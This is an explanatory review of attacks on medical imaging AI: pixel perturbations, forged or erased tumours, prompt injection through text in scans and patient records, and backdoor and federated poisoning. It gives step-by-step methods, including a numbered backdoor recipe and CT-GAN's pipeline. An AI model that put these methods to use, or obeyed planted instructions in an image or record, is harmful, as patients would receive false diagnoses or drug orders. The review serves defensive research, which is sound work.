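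On a success scale from 0 to 1, the attack scored 0.79 against InternVL and 0.75 against Qwen2.5-VL, two general models that anyone can download. It scored about 0.46 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose design is secret, and 0.39 against the specialized medical model MedVLM-R1. With a limit of 4 shades instead of 16, the score against Qwen2.5-VL fell to 0.43. Another language model assigned these scores by judging whether the false diagnosis was plausible, so they are not error rates like those Finlayson's team measured. The results still show that an attacker can influence a commercial model without knowing its parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025 and has since been replaced by newer versions.

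### One pattern for many images

FGSM and PGD calculate a new perturbation for each image. An attacker can avoid this step by using a patch, a visible pattern that covers part of the image. A program makes the patch by pasting a pattern into many training images at different positions, angles and sizes, then adjusting the pattern until the model gives the wrong diagnosis as often as possible.

In Finlayson and colleagues' 2018 tests, patches made on the target model reduced all three classifiers' accuracy to below 1%. Patches made on a surrogate model reduced accuracy to 3.9% on retinal photographs, 9.7% on chest X-rays and 1.37% on skin photographs. For X-rays and skin photographs, patches transferred better than the invisible perturbations.

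As a control, the researchers pasted in pieces of real medical images that the model had associated most strongly with the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, which suggests that the calculated pattern caused most of the damage. But on chest X-rays, the control cut the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539, hardly better than guessing, while accuracy stayed at 92.1%. Most of the test X-rays probably came from healthy patients, so a model could classify most of them correctly without being able to recognize a collapsed lung.

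A patch is visible to anyone who looks at the image. A universal perturbation is a single weak pattern, spread over the whole image, that is meant to work on many images, as a patch does, while being as faint as a PGD perturbation.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, made such a pattern for microscope images of tissue. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In pathology, it typically learns from millions of images and turns each new one into a list of numbers, called features. Developers then train a small classifier to make a diagnosis from the features. The team adjusted their pattern to make the features of the altered images as different as possible from those of the originals, rather than to produce a particular wrong diagnosis. Changing the features this way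 disrupts any classifier that uses them.

They calculated the pattern on one model, UNI2-h, from 900 images of nine tissue types, which took 13 minutes on a single graphics card. They then added the pattern to new images and tested seven foundation models on them. UNI2-h's accuracy fell to 12.27%, close to random guessing among nine types. The pattern also reduced the accuracy of the other six models, which had not been used to make it. Virchow2 fell from 97.23% to 25.52% and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise within the same limits had almost no effect. On tumour images from a different collection, the pattern lowered accuracy by about 20%.

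The team also measured how much effectiveness an attacker gives up by using one pattern for all images. Perturbations calculated separately for each image reduced accuracy from 97.37% to zero on those images, but only to 95.00% on other images. A pattern made for one tissue type reduced accuracy to 29.80% on new images of that type and had little effect on other types. Calculating the universal pattern on several models in turn made its effect more even across unfamiliar models but weaker on the models used to calculate it.

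Wang and colleagues' evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that an attacker could compromise even proprietary, regulated products in this way. They tested no commercial products, and they used small squares of tissue rather than whole slides. All seven models are vision transformers, a type of network that cuts an image into a grid of small squares, and the pattern often shows a matching grid. A product with a different design might resist it. The pattern could also change a pixel by up to 20 shades, about eight times the limit in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, although the altered images looked almost the same as the originals to the researchers.

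### Would a radiologist notice?

Some kinds of image hide perturbations better than others. Bortsova and colleagues compared altered and original images side by side and found that changes of two and a half shades were almost imperceptible in retinal and tissue images but faintly visible in X-rays. When the attacker had only a surrogate model, perturbations became visible before they reached their full effect. The researchers took this as a sign that medical models may be fairly hard to attack without inside knowledge. However, they judged visibility themselves and recommended a proper test with medical experts.

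In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested experts as well as a model, using a different kind of alteration. They trained the model to recognize breast cancer on mammograms from 1,284 women. They used a generative adversarial network, a program that learns to produce realistic images, to remove cancers from real mammograms or insert them into healthy ones. The alterations changed the model's answer on 251 (69.1%) of the 363 test images it had originally classified correctly. Its answer changed on 42 of the 44 images with a cancer removed and 209 of the 319 with one inserted.

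Five breast imaging specialists then looked at 436 mammograms, half of them altered, and judged whether each was real. They caught between 29% and 71% of the altered images and classified 53% to 82% of all the images correctly. The most successful reader had seven years of experience, and the one who caught the fewest fakes had 14. The readers then studied 100 pairs of real and altered mammograms, with the differences displayed beside them, and took a similar test with new images. Two of them caught significantly more fakes than before, one caught significantly fewer, and the overall range was now 46% to 82%.

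These figures are of little use for judging PGD, because the alterations changed the visible anatomy. Finding no cancer in a mammogram from which someone has convincingly erased it is a different sort of mistake from missing a cancer that is still plainly there. The test was also artificial in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The readers were looking for fakes, which would help them, but they saw images at reduced resolution and had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

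### Results that change with the test

In 2023, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues disputed the impression left by early experiments that anyone with full access to a medical model could make it fail every time. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, they reviewed 16 earlier papers on chest X-rays and found that each had used only one dataset. Nine had tested only one architecture, and just two had included a strong defence such as adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images.

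Their own experiment covered three datasets, seven models and 18 diseases, and used PGD with 25 steps and a limit of one shade. They first measured how often a model's top-ranked disease was still correct after the attack. The most robust model, trained on a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), was right 15.4% of the time. It was about ten times as robust as the weakest, which was trained on a dataset called CheXpert. They then measured how many of the correct diseases remained among the model's top three. By this measure, a model trained on several datasets combined was the most robust, at 35.6%. The better architecture also varied by dataset, with a ResNet more robust on one and a DenseNet on another.

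The combined model's top-three result fell from 32.12% to 11.12% when the attacker aimed for combinations of diseases that rarely occur together and could therefore badly mislead a doctor.

These results show that PGD doesn't always succeed, but the models still aren't safe, since a model that is right 15.4% of the time fails on most patients. Some of the robustness may also be due to incomplete attacks. When Ghamizi and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes, the share of correct top-ranked diseases rose from 3.84% to 8.06%. A thorough attack would do at least as well with a larger limit, because it allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The researchers suspected that 25 steps were too few.

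How well a model resists an attack can also depend on its task. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, compared several attacks on three architectures. In a test for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, PGD cut a DenseNet's AUROC from 0.79 to 0.45 but a ResNet's only from 0.76 to 0.75. When the task was to recognize many diseases at once, PGD cut the ResNet's score from 0.78 to 0.50, so the atelectasis result alone would be a poor reason for a hospital to buy the ResNet.

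Even the atelectasis result is doubtful evidence of robustness. One step of FGSM did slightly more damage to the ResNet than repeated steps of PGD, but PGD should do more if both attacks have the same limit on how much they can change the image. The FGSM images were also visibly noisier, so the limits may have differed.

High success rates can also mislead. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran 3,500 combinations of model, dataset and attack and found almost no correlation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it degraded the image. Attacks that combined several surrogates transferred 92.3% of the time, against about 81% for the others. But the models were trained only on ImageNet and had never learned to recognize a disease. They would have got most diagnoses wrong without any attack, so the percentages can't be applied to diagnostic products.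 The advantage of using several surrogates is more believable, because Wang and colleagues found something similar with working models.

### Perturbations that keep the texture of a real scan

Limiting a perturbation to a few shades per pixel keeps it faint, but doesn't ensure that the altered image looks like something a scanner would produce. PGD tends to add a fine grain unrelated to anatomy. Researchers can measure such differences with radiomic features, which are numbers that describe a scan's texture, structure and brightness. In *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024), Konz, Osuala and colleagues used these features to build a measure that compares sets of medical images, and found that it responds to adversarial attacks.

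Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, asked whether an attack could still work if it had to keep this distance very small. They used a particle swarm, a search that repeatedly moves many candidate perturbations towards the best ones found so far. The search altered the coarse and fine patterns that make up the image, looking for changes that misled the model while keeping the radiomic distance low. Across several medical models, perturbations with a distance of 0.05 or less consistently had no meaningful effect.

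Mahmoud and colleagues interpret this as a basic limit on adversarial attacks, but their failed search can't support such a strong claim because it did not use gradients. In the worked example, the gradient immediately shows the attacker which way to move each of 50,176 pixels, while a swarm search has to find these directions by trial and error. A gradient-based search under the same restriction might find perturbations that the swarm missed.

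Even if the limit holds, it matters only where something enforces it. An intruder needs an image that nobody questions, and radiologists do not calculate radiomic distances. PGD can exceed the limit and still produce an X-ray that looks normal on the screen.

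## How can an attacker fake a disease or plant instructions in an image?

A perturbation misleads the model but leaves the disease visible, so a radiologist who reads the scan carefully can still catch the error. An attacker can also deceive the radiologist by changing what the scan shows. With a generative model, the attacker can add a tumour to a scan of a healthy lung or remove one from a scan of a diseased lung, much as Zhou and colleagues did with cancers in mammograms. If the hospital uses a vision-language model, the attacker can also write an instruction into the image for the model to read.

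### Why a faked lesion needs no knowledge of the model

PGD exploits weaknesses in a particular network, so it needs that network's gradients or a good surrogate. A faked lesion instead contains the features that the model was trained to recognize. The model describes the image correctly, but the image no longer matches the patient. A model that is better at finding tumours should therefore also be more likely to report a convincing fake as a tumour. The attacker needs examples of the disease rather than details of the model, and public datasets provide plenty.

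If an attacker forges the scan before the gateway copies it, the radiologist and the model will probably reach the same wrong diagnosis, so the hospital can't rely on either to catch the other's mistake.

### CT-GAN

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built a program that adds lung cancer to CT scans or removes it. The program uses generative adversarial networks, each of which consists of two competing parts. A generator fills a gap in an image, a discriminator tries to tell the result from a real image, and each improves in response to the other. A lung scan can contain 157 million voxels (three-dimensional pixels), far too many for the networks of the time, so CT-GAN alters only a small block:

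1. It picks a location. To add cancer, this can be a random point near the middle of a lung. To remove cancer, it is the largest nodule in the scan.
2. It cuts out the surrounding tissue and rescales it to a cube of 32 voxels a side.
3. It blanks out the central 16 × 16 × 16 voxels.
4. The generator fills the gap to fit the tissue around it.
5. The program restores the original scale, adds noise that matches the scan's own grain, blends the edges and pastes the block back.
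6. It repeats the process until it has added up to four tumours, or until no nodule wider than 3 mm remains.

The team trained one network only on nodules at least 10 mm wide, so it always fills the gap with something that looks like cancer. They trained the other on harmless nodules under 3 mm, so it fills the gap with healthy-looking tissue. The training images came from a free collection of 888 scans. Only 169 nodules in the collection were the right size for the first network, so the team flipped, shifted and rotated them to make 11,323 examples. Each network took 26 hours to train on one graphics card. The finished program runs without human help, so malware could carry it into a hospital system with no internet connection.

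Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that any of them had been tampered with. CT-GAN had added cancer to 30 of the scans and removed it from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 29, 30 and 30 of the 30 patients with fake tumours, and judged that a third of those tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. They missed the cancer in 28, 27 and 26 of the 30 patients whose tumours CT-GAN had erased. That is 90% of the readings of those 30 scans, below the 94% and 95.8% that the paper gives in different places. The radiologists made only one error in 60 readings of the 20 untouched scans, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

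The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Fake tumours now succeeded 60% or 70% of the time and removals 87% or 90% (the paper again gives two figures for each). The radiologists also marked some genuine tumours as fake and had little confidence in their answers. These percentages are rough because there were only five scans of each type, but they suggest that a warning helps more against added tumours than erased ones, which makes sense because an added tumour gives the radiologist something to inspect.

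The team also tried a cruder forgery, automatically pasting real tumours from other patients into ten scans. This was much less convincing. One of the radiologists identified all ten, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong grain.

The researchers also tested a screening model that had won a $1 million competition in 2017. It reported cancer in all 30 patients with fake tumours. According to their detailed results, it also still found cancer in four of the 30 patients with erased tumours, although Mirsky and colleagues write that the tampering fooled it completely.

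The team tested whether an attacker could reach the scans by trying to break into a hospital's radiology department, with the hospital's permission. One night they waited for cleaning staff to open the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a cheap pocket-sized computer, between the CT scanner's workstation and the PACS network. They disguised the device with a 3D-printed logo of the scanner's manufacturer and hid it under a floor panel. Installation took 30 seconds. They could then control the device by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

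They scanned a medical dummy to check that they could intercept and manipulate the images. The scanner's system sent the scan twice, once openly and once over a connection that should have encrypted it but didn't. Within ten minutes the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. This test was separate from the reader trials, in which radiologists diagnosed altered scans from the public collection. Nobody at the hospital diagnosed a patient from a forged scan.

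### Jekyll

CT-GAN suits diseases that form a compact lump. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) was designed to fake conditions that affect a larger area, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or diabetic eye disease. It redraws the whole image in one step. Mangaokar and colleagues present this as simpler than CT-GAN, which they say needs manual touch-ups, but CT-GAN's touch-ups are automatic.

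Jekyll learns from separate collections of images of healthy and diseased patients, because the ideal training data, pairs of images showing the same patient with and without the disease, are rarely available. One generator, G, turns a healthy image x into a diseased one, and another, F, turns it back. Training rewards the pair when F(G(x)) ≈ x, which discourages G from producing an image of a different patient. Two other networks check that the result shows the disease and still looks like the same person. Without the disease check, the success rate for enlarged hearts fell from 82.8% to 49.4%.

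The researchers measured success with separate classifiers that had played no part in the training:

| Faked condition | Classifier detects the disease | Classifier still recognizes the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 82.8% | 95.2% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 95.7% | 94.4% |
| Advanced diabetic eye disease | 100% | 88.4% |

Jekyll can also fake a disease that worsens between visits. The attacker can mix the healthy X-ray I₀ with the fake I₁ as αI₁ + (1 − α)I₀ and raise α at each visit. A doctor who checked several examples found the intermediate stages of heart enlargement plausible. Mirsky and colleagues also report that they could make a fake tumour grow.

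Three hospital doctors, none of them a radiologist, then looked for enlarged hearts in X-rays without being told that some were fake. At least two of the three saw the condition in 80% of the fakes and 88% of the genuine cases. When asked to separate 50 fakes from 50 real images, they were right 50.3% of the time on average, about the same as guessing. The test favoured Jekyll, because the researchers chose fakes that a classifier had already rated as probably diseased and sharpened blurry watermarks that could have revealed the fakes. The images were also only 256 pixels wide, much coarser than a hospital X-ray.

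### A generated image that deceives only the model

A generative model can also mislead a classifier without faking a disease. In August 2026, Pal and colleagues used a diffusion model to make chest X-rays that look unchanged to a doctor but mislead a classifier. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, guided by a text description. The team's program adds noise to an X-ray and has the model reconstruct the image from a short prompt containing a made-up word. It then adjusts the prompt's numerical representation until the classifier misdiagnoses the reconstructed X-ray. Each adjustment depends on the classifier's gradients, so this is a white-box attack, like PGD.

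The attack did more damage than PGD in all six comparisons. In the atelectasis test, it cut the DenseNet's AUROC to 0.39, compared with 0.45 for PGD, and its images were closer to the originals. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the atelectasis images but only 73.8% of those from the multi-disease test. In the remaining quarter of the multi-disease images, the attack may have partly succeeded by changing the visible findings.

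The team tried adversarial training on a model that recognized many diseases. Its AUROC was 0.80 on ordinary images and 0.44 under the diffusion attack. Retraining raised the AUROC under attack to 0.49 when attacked images made up 50% of the sample, and to 0.54 when they made up 75%. Even the 0.54 result recovered only about a quarter of the loss and left the model barely better than guessing. Against PGD, the same training raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.60. Blurring or compressing the images helped even less.

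Adversarial training would not be a sensible defence against CT-GAN erasing tumours from scans. The developer would have to label scans with no visible tumour as cancer, which would teach the model to report cancer without evidence.

### Can radiologists spot synthetic images?

CT-GAN and Jekyll required someone to train a network, but commercial chatbots can now draw X-rays on request. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists and 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. When the radiologists first rated the quality of images made with ChatGPT, without knowing the study's purpose, only 41% noticed that some were artificial. Once they knew, they distinguished real from synthetic images with 75% accuracy on average (range 58% to 92%). Years of experience made no difference. Common giveaways were bones that were too smooth, spines that were too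 straight and lungs that were too symmetrical. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) also lists uniform grain, which appeared in 35% of cases.

Those images were entirely synthetic, but an attacker would more likely start from a real patient's scan. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using image generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists recognized 56.1% of the synthetic X-rays made from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding a disease to a real, normal X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of genuine X-rays synthetic.

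Even that modest rate of false alarms would be a problem in a hospital. If one in every 10,000 X-rays were forged, radiologists who performed as in the study would flag about 760 of the genuine images and have only a one-in-three chance of catching the fake. In practice they would probably suspect forgery less often, since 80% of the images in the study were synthetic, but then they would also miss more fakes.

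When the radiologists saw a genuine X-ray of the same disease beside the fake, they picked out 79.1% of the OpenAI images and 84.4% of the Google images they had previously missed. A hospital rarely has such an image. It may have the patient's earlier scans, but the study didn't test that comparison. The study also checked only whether the fakes looked real, not whether they would lead to the intended diagnosis.

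Brain scans give similar results. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* (2026), two neuroradiologists recognized about 19% of the synthetic scans as fake and wrongly suspected about 17% of the real ones. Sixteen radiologists in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025) rated real scans only slightly more realistic than generated ones. The researchers in both studies made the images for medical purposes and weren't trying to deceive anyone.

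### Instructions that a model reads in the image

Vision-language models sometimes rely less on the image than a radiologist does. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026), researchers asked such models about a finding before and after erasing it. They scored each model by taking the share of original images in which it reported the finding and subtracting the share of edited images in which it still did. A model that said yes to every question would score zero. An attacker who erases a tumour may therefore deceive the radiologist while the model still correctly reports the tumour, because its answer didn't depend on seeing it.

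Vision-language models have a weakness that ordinary classifiers don't, because they can treat text in an image as an instruction rather than only as a visual pattern. The model converts the image and the user's question into one sequence of numbers, which a single network processes. In training, the network has learned both to recognize writing in pictures and to follow written instructions, but it has no reliable way to distinguish the doctor's words from words in the scan. An attacker can therefore add a written instruction to the image to describe the organ as healthy, which is called prompt injection.

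Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs and microscope images. They placed the instruction in the typed prompt, in the image itself or in an image shown just before it. The written text was either large and clear, faint or tiny. Across 594 attacks, all four models they tested missed more cancers:

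| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many cancers even without an attack, and some often failed to name the organ, so a hospital would have had little reason to trust them. The attack still caused a large increase in missed cancers, and the attacker needed no access to the models' parameters. Faint writing worked about as well as clear writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but on Claude 3 Opus, switching from clear to faint writing reduced the share of missed cancers from 69% to 14%.

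Clusmann and colleagues suggest several ways an attacker could get instructions to the model, including a disc of scans from an outside clinic and a malicious browser extension that alters what the doctor sends. They also list metadata as a possible hiding place, though they didn't test it. A DICOM file has many text fields, and software that passed them to the model would also pass along any instructions in them, which a radiologist looking at the picture wouldn't see.

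The researchers tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer. Neither measure worked on three of the models, but the ethical instruction cut the share of attacks that succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Vision-language models are also vulnerable to the older kind of attack. Chang and colleagues used PGD, with full access to the model's parameters, to push a medical model towards chosen wrong answers while changing each pixel by at most four shades. On X-rays, the model's accuracy fell from 70.0% to 16.7%, and it gave the attacker's chosen answer 76.3% of the time. The attack produced the chosen answer 59.0% of the time on CT scans and 54.3% on MRI scans. Some questions were as simple as what type of scan the image was, so these figures aren't rates of missed disease.

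In a separate experiment, they planted text in patients' electronic records to target AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as updating those records. The text posed as an urgent clinical alert or a message from a doctor, and instructed the agent to order a drug. It substantially disrupted three small OpenAI models. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, resisted the fake alert better than the fake doctor's message. An agent that handles imaging reports could presumably encounter the same kind of planted text in them.

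### Tests on newer models

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 clips of surgical video, with questions such as whether there was bleeding or whether a surgical sponge was visible. When false text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0.74 to 0.22 for the older Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 0.65 to 0.24 for OpenAI's o4-mini-high, and from 0.70 to 0.16 for the Chinese model Qwen 2.5-VL.

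The attack worked in both directions. Text that falsely reported bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy on clips without bleeding from 0.70 to 0.03. Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to judge the blood's colour, flow, source and quantity before answering. The false text also made these intermediate judgements less accurate, so it did more than replace the final answer. Reasoning in steps helped Qwen but made o4-mini-high worse.

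Google's newer model resisted better than its predecessor, and sometimes warned that the text didn't match the video. However, all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. The results show that the weakness persisted through at least one generation of improvement, but they don't measure the success rate against models from late 2026.

### How the attacks compare

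| | Small perturbation | Faked or erased finding | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The model's parameters, a surrogate or many queries | Example images of the disease, or a commercial image generator | That the model reads text, and roughly what it will be asked |
| Who is deceived | The model | The clinician and usually the model | The model |
| What might reveal it | The model's answer conflicts with the visible disease | Earlier scans, a repeat scan or a biopsy | Visible or faint text, odd metadata, or an answer that conflicts with the image |

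Pal and colleagues' diffusion attack belongs in the first column, despite the way it makes its images.

A faked tumour is likely to be discovered sooner than an erased one. Doctors usually follow up a suspected cancer with more tests, and a biopsy would find nothing, though by then the patient might already have had an unnecessary procedure. If a tumour has been erased, the scan looks clear, and doctors may not order more tests until symptoms appear.

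Planted text should be the easiest to detect because software can search an image for writing, but a hospital can't reject every image that contains words. Genuine scans often include the patient's name, a left or right marker, or the machine's settings. Zhang and colleagues disguised false text as device information in clips that showed bleeding. The disguised text misled o4-mini-high as often as the undisguised version, with accuracy at 0.50 in both cases, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was still 0.93.

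## How can a model be corrupted before a hospital uses it?

An attacker who can influence a model's training can build in errors before a hospital installs it, whereas one who alters or forges scans has to reach every scan he wants the model to misread. The best-known method is a backdoor, a hidden rule learned in training that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears in the image.

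### How a backdoor works

Suppose a company is training a model to recognize pneumonia, and one of the people who supply its X-rays wants the finished model to clear certain patients.

1. He takes some X-rays that show pneumonia and adds a small white square to the same corner of each.
2. He changes their labels from "pneumonia" to "normal" and mixes them in with the rest.
3. The company trains the model on the whole collection.
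4. It tests the model on new X-rays. None of them has the square, so the model does well and the company releases it.
5. He adds the square to a patient's X-ray, and the model reports no pneumonia.

Training favours any rule that reduces the model's error. The marked X-rays look like pneumonia but have the label "normal", and only the square distinguishes them from X-rays labelled "pneumonia". The model can therefore match their labels by treating the square as strong evidence of health.

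The simple model from the earlier worked example, with one fixed weight per pixel, shows why the company's tests miss this. Suppose the square covers nine pixels in a corner that is black on ordinary X-rays, and training has given each of those pixels a weight of −1. Black counts as 0, so the nine weights add nothing to the score of an ordinary X-ray. A white square lowers the score by 9. A patient's score of 4, or a 98% probability of pneumonia, would drop to −5, or 0.7%.

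Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, carried out this attack on a public set of 4,708 training X-rays. The results are averages over five runs:

| Training X-rays poisoned | Marked pneumonia X-rays that the model cleared | Accuracy on ordinary X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 86.6% |
| 1% (about 47) | 98.9% | 86.9% |
| 5% (about 235) | 99.9% | 86.2% |
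| 10% (about 471) | 100% | 75.6% |

Altering about 47 X-rays was enough to corrupt the model, with no visible effect on its ordinary accuracy. When 10% of the X-rays were altered, accuracy fell on average and varied widely between runs, which might expose the attack. However, the images were only 28 pixels wide, and the square added to the altered ones took up more than a tenth of that width. A radiologist would very likely notice a mark of that proportion on a full-size X-ray.

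To use this kind of backdoor, an attacker needs access first to the training data and later to the patient's image. A physical trigger could make the second step easier. In *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors, the researchers trained a model to misread traffic signs that had a yellow square on them. When they stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign, the model identified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The equivalent in radiology might be a small metal object next to the patient, though neither study tried that.

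### Wrong labels and correct labels

A reviewer who reread the marked X-rays could catch the attack, because their labels are plainly wrong. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls such attacks "dirty-label." In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the class he wants, such as X-rays of healthy lungs, and leaves the labels alone, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with them. The method also suits an insider who can alter images in the archive but cannot control how others label them.

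A model is less likely to learn a clean-label trigger, because it can already recognize healthy lungs from the anatomy, but the attack can still work. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports tests on a standard dataset of small everyday photographs. The researchers added a faint pattern, 10 shades out of 256, to one training photograph. The same pattern then caused the wrong answer on 74% of test images, and a stronger version caused it on 96%. When they used a much fainter pattern on 20 training photographs, success fell to 37%. On another dataset they poisoned 520 photographs, and success fell from 89% to 50% when they weakened the pattern from 18 shades to 12. The number of images an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the trigger and the dataset.

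### Changing the weights directly

An attacker who trains the model, or who can overwrite its file, can corrupt it without tampering with the training data. *BadNets* considers a customer who pays someone else to train a network and accepts it if it is accurate enough on private test images. A dishonest trainer can add poisoned images, change the training settings or set the network's parameters by hand.

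*BadNets* mainly poisoned the training data, but some of its attacks on a model that reads handwritten digits also required adjusting the training settings. A hospital employee who can only contribute X-rays couldn't change those settings, which limits how far the evidence applies to that kind of attacker.

### Federated learning

Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling their scans. In federated learning, a central server sends the current model to every hospital. Each hospital trains it on its own scans and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes, updates the model and starts another round:

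w_new = w + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ)/n

Here w is a parameter, n is the number of hospitals and each Δ is one hospital's proposed change.

If 20 hospitals take part, each has a twentieth of the influence, but the formula doesn't limit the size of a change. Suppose an intruder controls one hospital's computer and wants to raise a parameter by 0.1. If the other hospitals' changes to that parameter cancel out, he can submit a change of 2. Every hospital then receives the corrupted model. The server can't check the intruder's change against the scans behind it, because the system is designed to keep those scans private.

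The server in a federated system can discard extreme changes, for instance by using the median instead of the average. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider such methods inadequate against a skilled attacker, who can keep his changes within the normal range. They still recommend these methods as the main defence for federated systems, presumably because they at least stop crude attacks.

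The attacker also has to preserve the model's ordinary performance. *BadNets* describes an earlier experiment in collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify one chosen category 99% of the time. Anyone who tested that model would probably have noticed the errors. A backdoor avoids this problem because it causes errors only when the trigger is present.

### Downloaded weights

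If a hospital retrains only the last layers of a downloaded network, as in ENISA's osteoporosis example, any backdoor in the early layers stays in place. *BadNets* found first-layer filters that responded specifically to the trigger in the digit-reading network, but found none in the traffic-sign network.

The hospital's own images don't contain the trigger, so retraining doesn't teach the new layers to ignore it or to connect it with a particular diagnosis. The attacker may therefore be able to cause errors but not choose which ones. For this attack, *BadNets* aims only to make the retrained model give a different answer from a model that wasn't tampered with when the trigger is present.

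Retraining the whole network might weaken the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, taught a language model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued training on clean text, the backdoor gradually faded, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive all the later training that a commercial model goes through.

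Medical vision-language models, such as the publicly available MedCLIP, learn to match medical images with text, which exposes them to another kind of attack. Chang and colleagues explain that, because properly paired images and reports are scarce, such models often learn from unpaired or loosely matched ones, which makes them "intrinsically 'poisoned'". These mismatches are unintentional, but they could hide deliberate ones. An attacker could add a mark to X-rays of pneumonia and pair them with descriptions of healthy lungs, and the model would learn to match the mark with the word "normal". Chang and colleagues think that researchers who publish datasets and foundation models may be best placed to do this, since many others build on their work.

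### Are 100 to 500 images enough?

Drawing on 41 security studies, Abtahi and colleagues concluded in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in January 2026 that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model whatever the size of the dataset, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. If they are right, collecting more data does not protect a model against poisoning. In their opening example, about 250 poisoned images among a million, or 0.025%, make a model miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

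The evidence that an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from language models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. This is good evidence about language models, but the experiments included no images.

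Abtahi and colleagues say that attacks on the convolutional networks used in radiology and pathology take 100 to 500 poisoned images and have success rates of 70% to 95%. They cite the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, whose experiments used handwritten digits and 8,612 pictures of traffic signs. *BadNets* measured poisoning as a share of the data, and its digit attack worked with 10% of the training set, which would be about 6,000 images. Abtahi and colleagues also cite it for the claim that poisoning a network takes about 200 to 400 images whether it was trained on 10,000 images or a million, but *BadNets* made no such comparison. A footnote to their table points to ten more references in a supplement, so other support may exist.

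Two other citations are weak. Abtahi and colleagues cite a 2018 paper for the figures on vision transformers, which did not appear until 2020. For the statement that researchers have poisoned medical imaging models with small samples, they cite *BadNets* and a study of whether AI can recognize a patient's race from scans, which was not about poisoning.

They also offer repetition as an explanation for the fixed number. Training usually passes over the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures in total. But training repeats every clean image just as often, so the proportion of poisoned images stays the same. Repetition alone can't explain why a larger clean dataset wouldn't dilute the poison.

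Tamang's experiment did use medical images, and it needed only about 47 poisoned ones, fewer than Abtahi and colleagues' minimum. But those 47 were 1% of a small dataset, and Tamang did not vary the dataset's size. Testing the claim would require adding clean X-rays while keeping the number of poisoned ones constant, which none of these studies did. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), which Abtahi and colleagues also cite, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that results were highly sensitive to the test set-up and might not carry over to realistic conditions.

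### Scenarios and detection times

Abtahi and colleagues then imagine eight attacks on healthcare systems. Three involve imaging models:

| Imagined attack | Method | Estimated time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia model | An insider adds 250 to 300 images through the PACS | 6 to 12 months |
| Federated pathology model | One of 20 to 50 institutions submits poisoned updates | More than a year |
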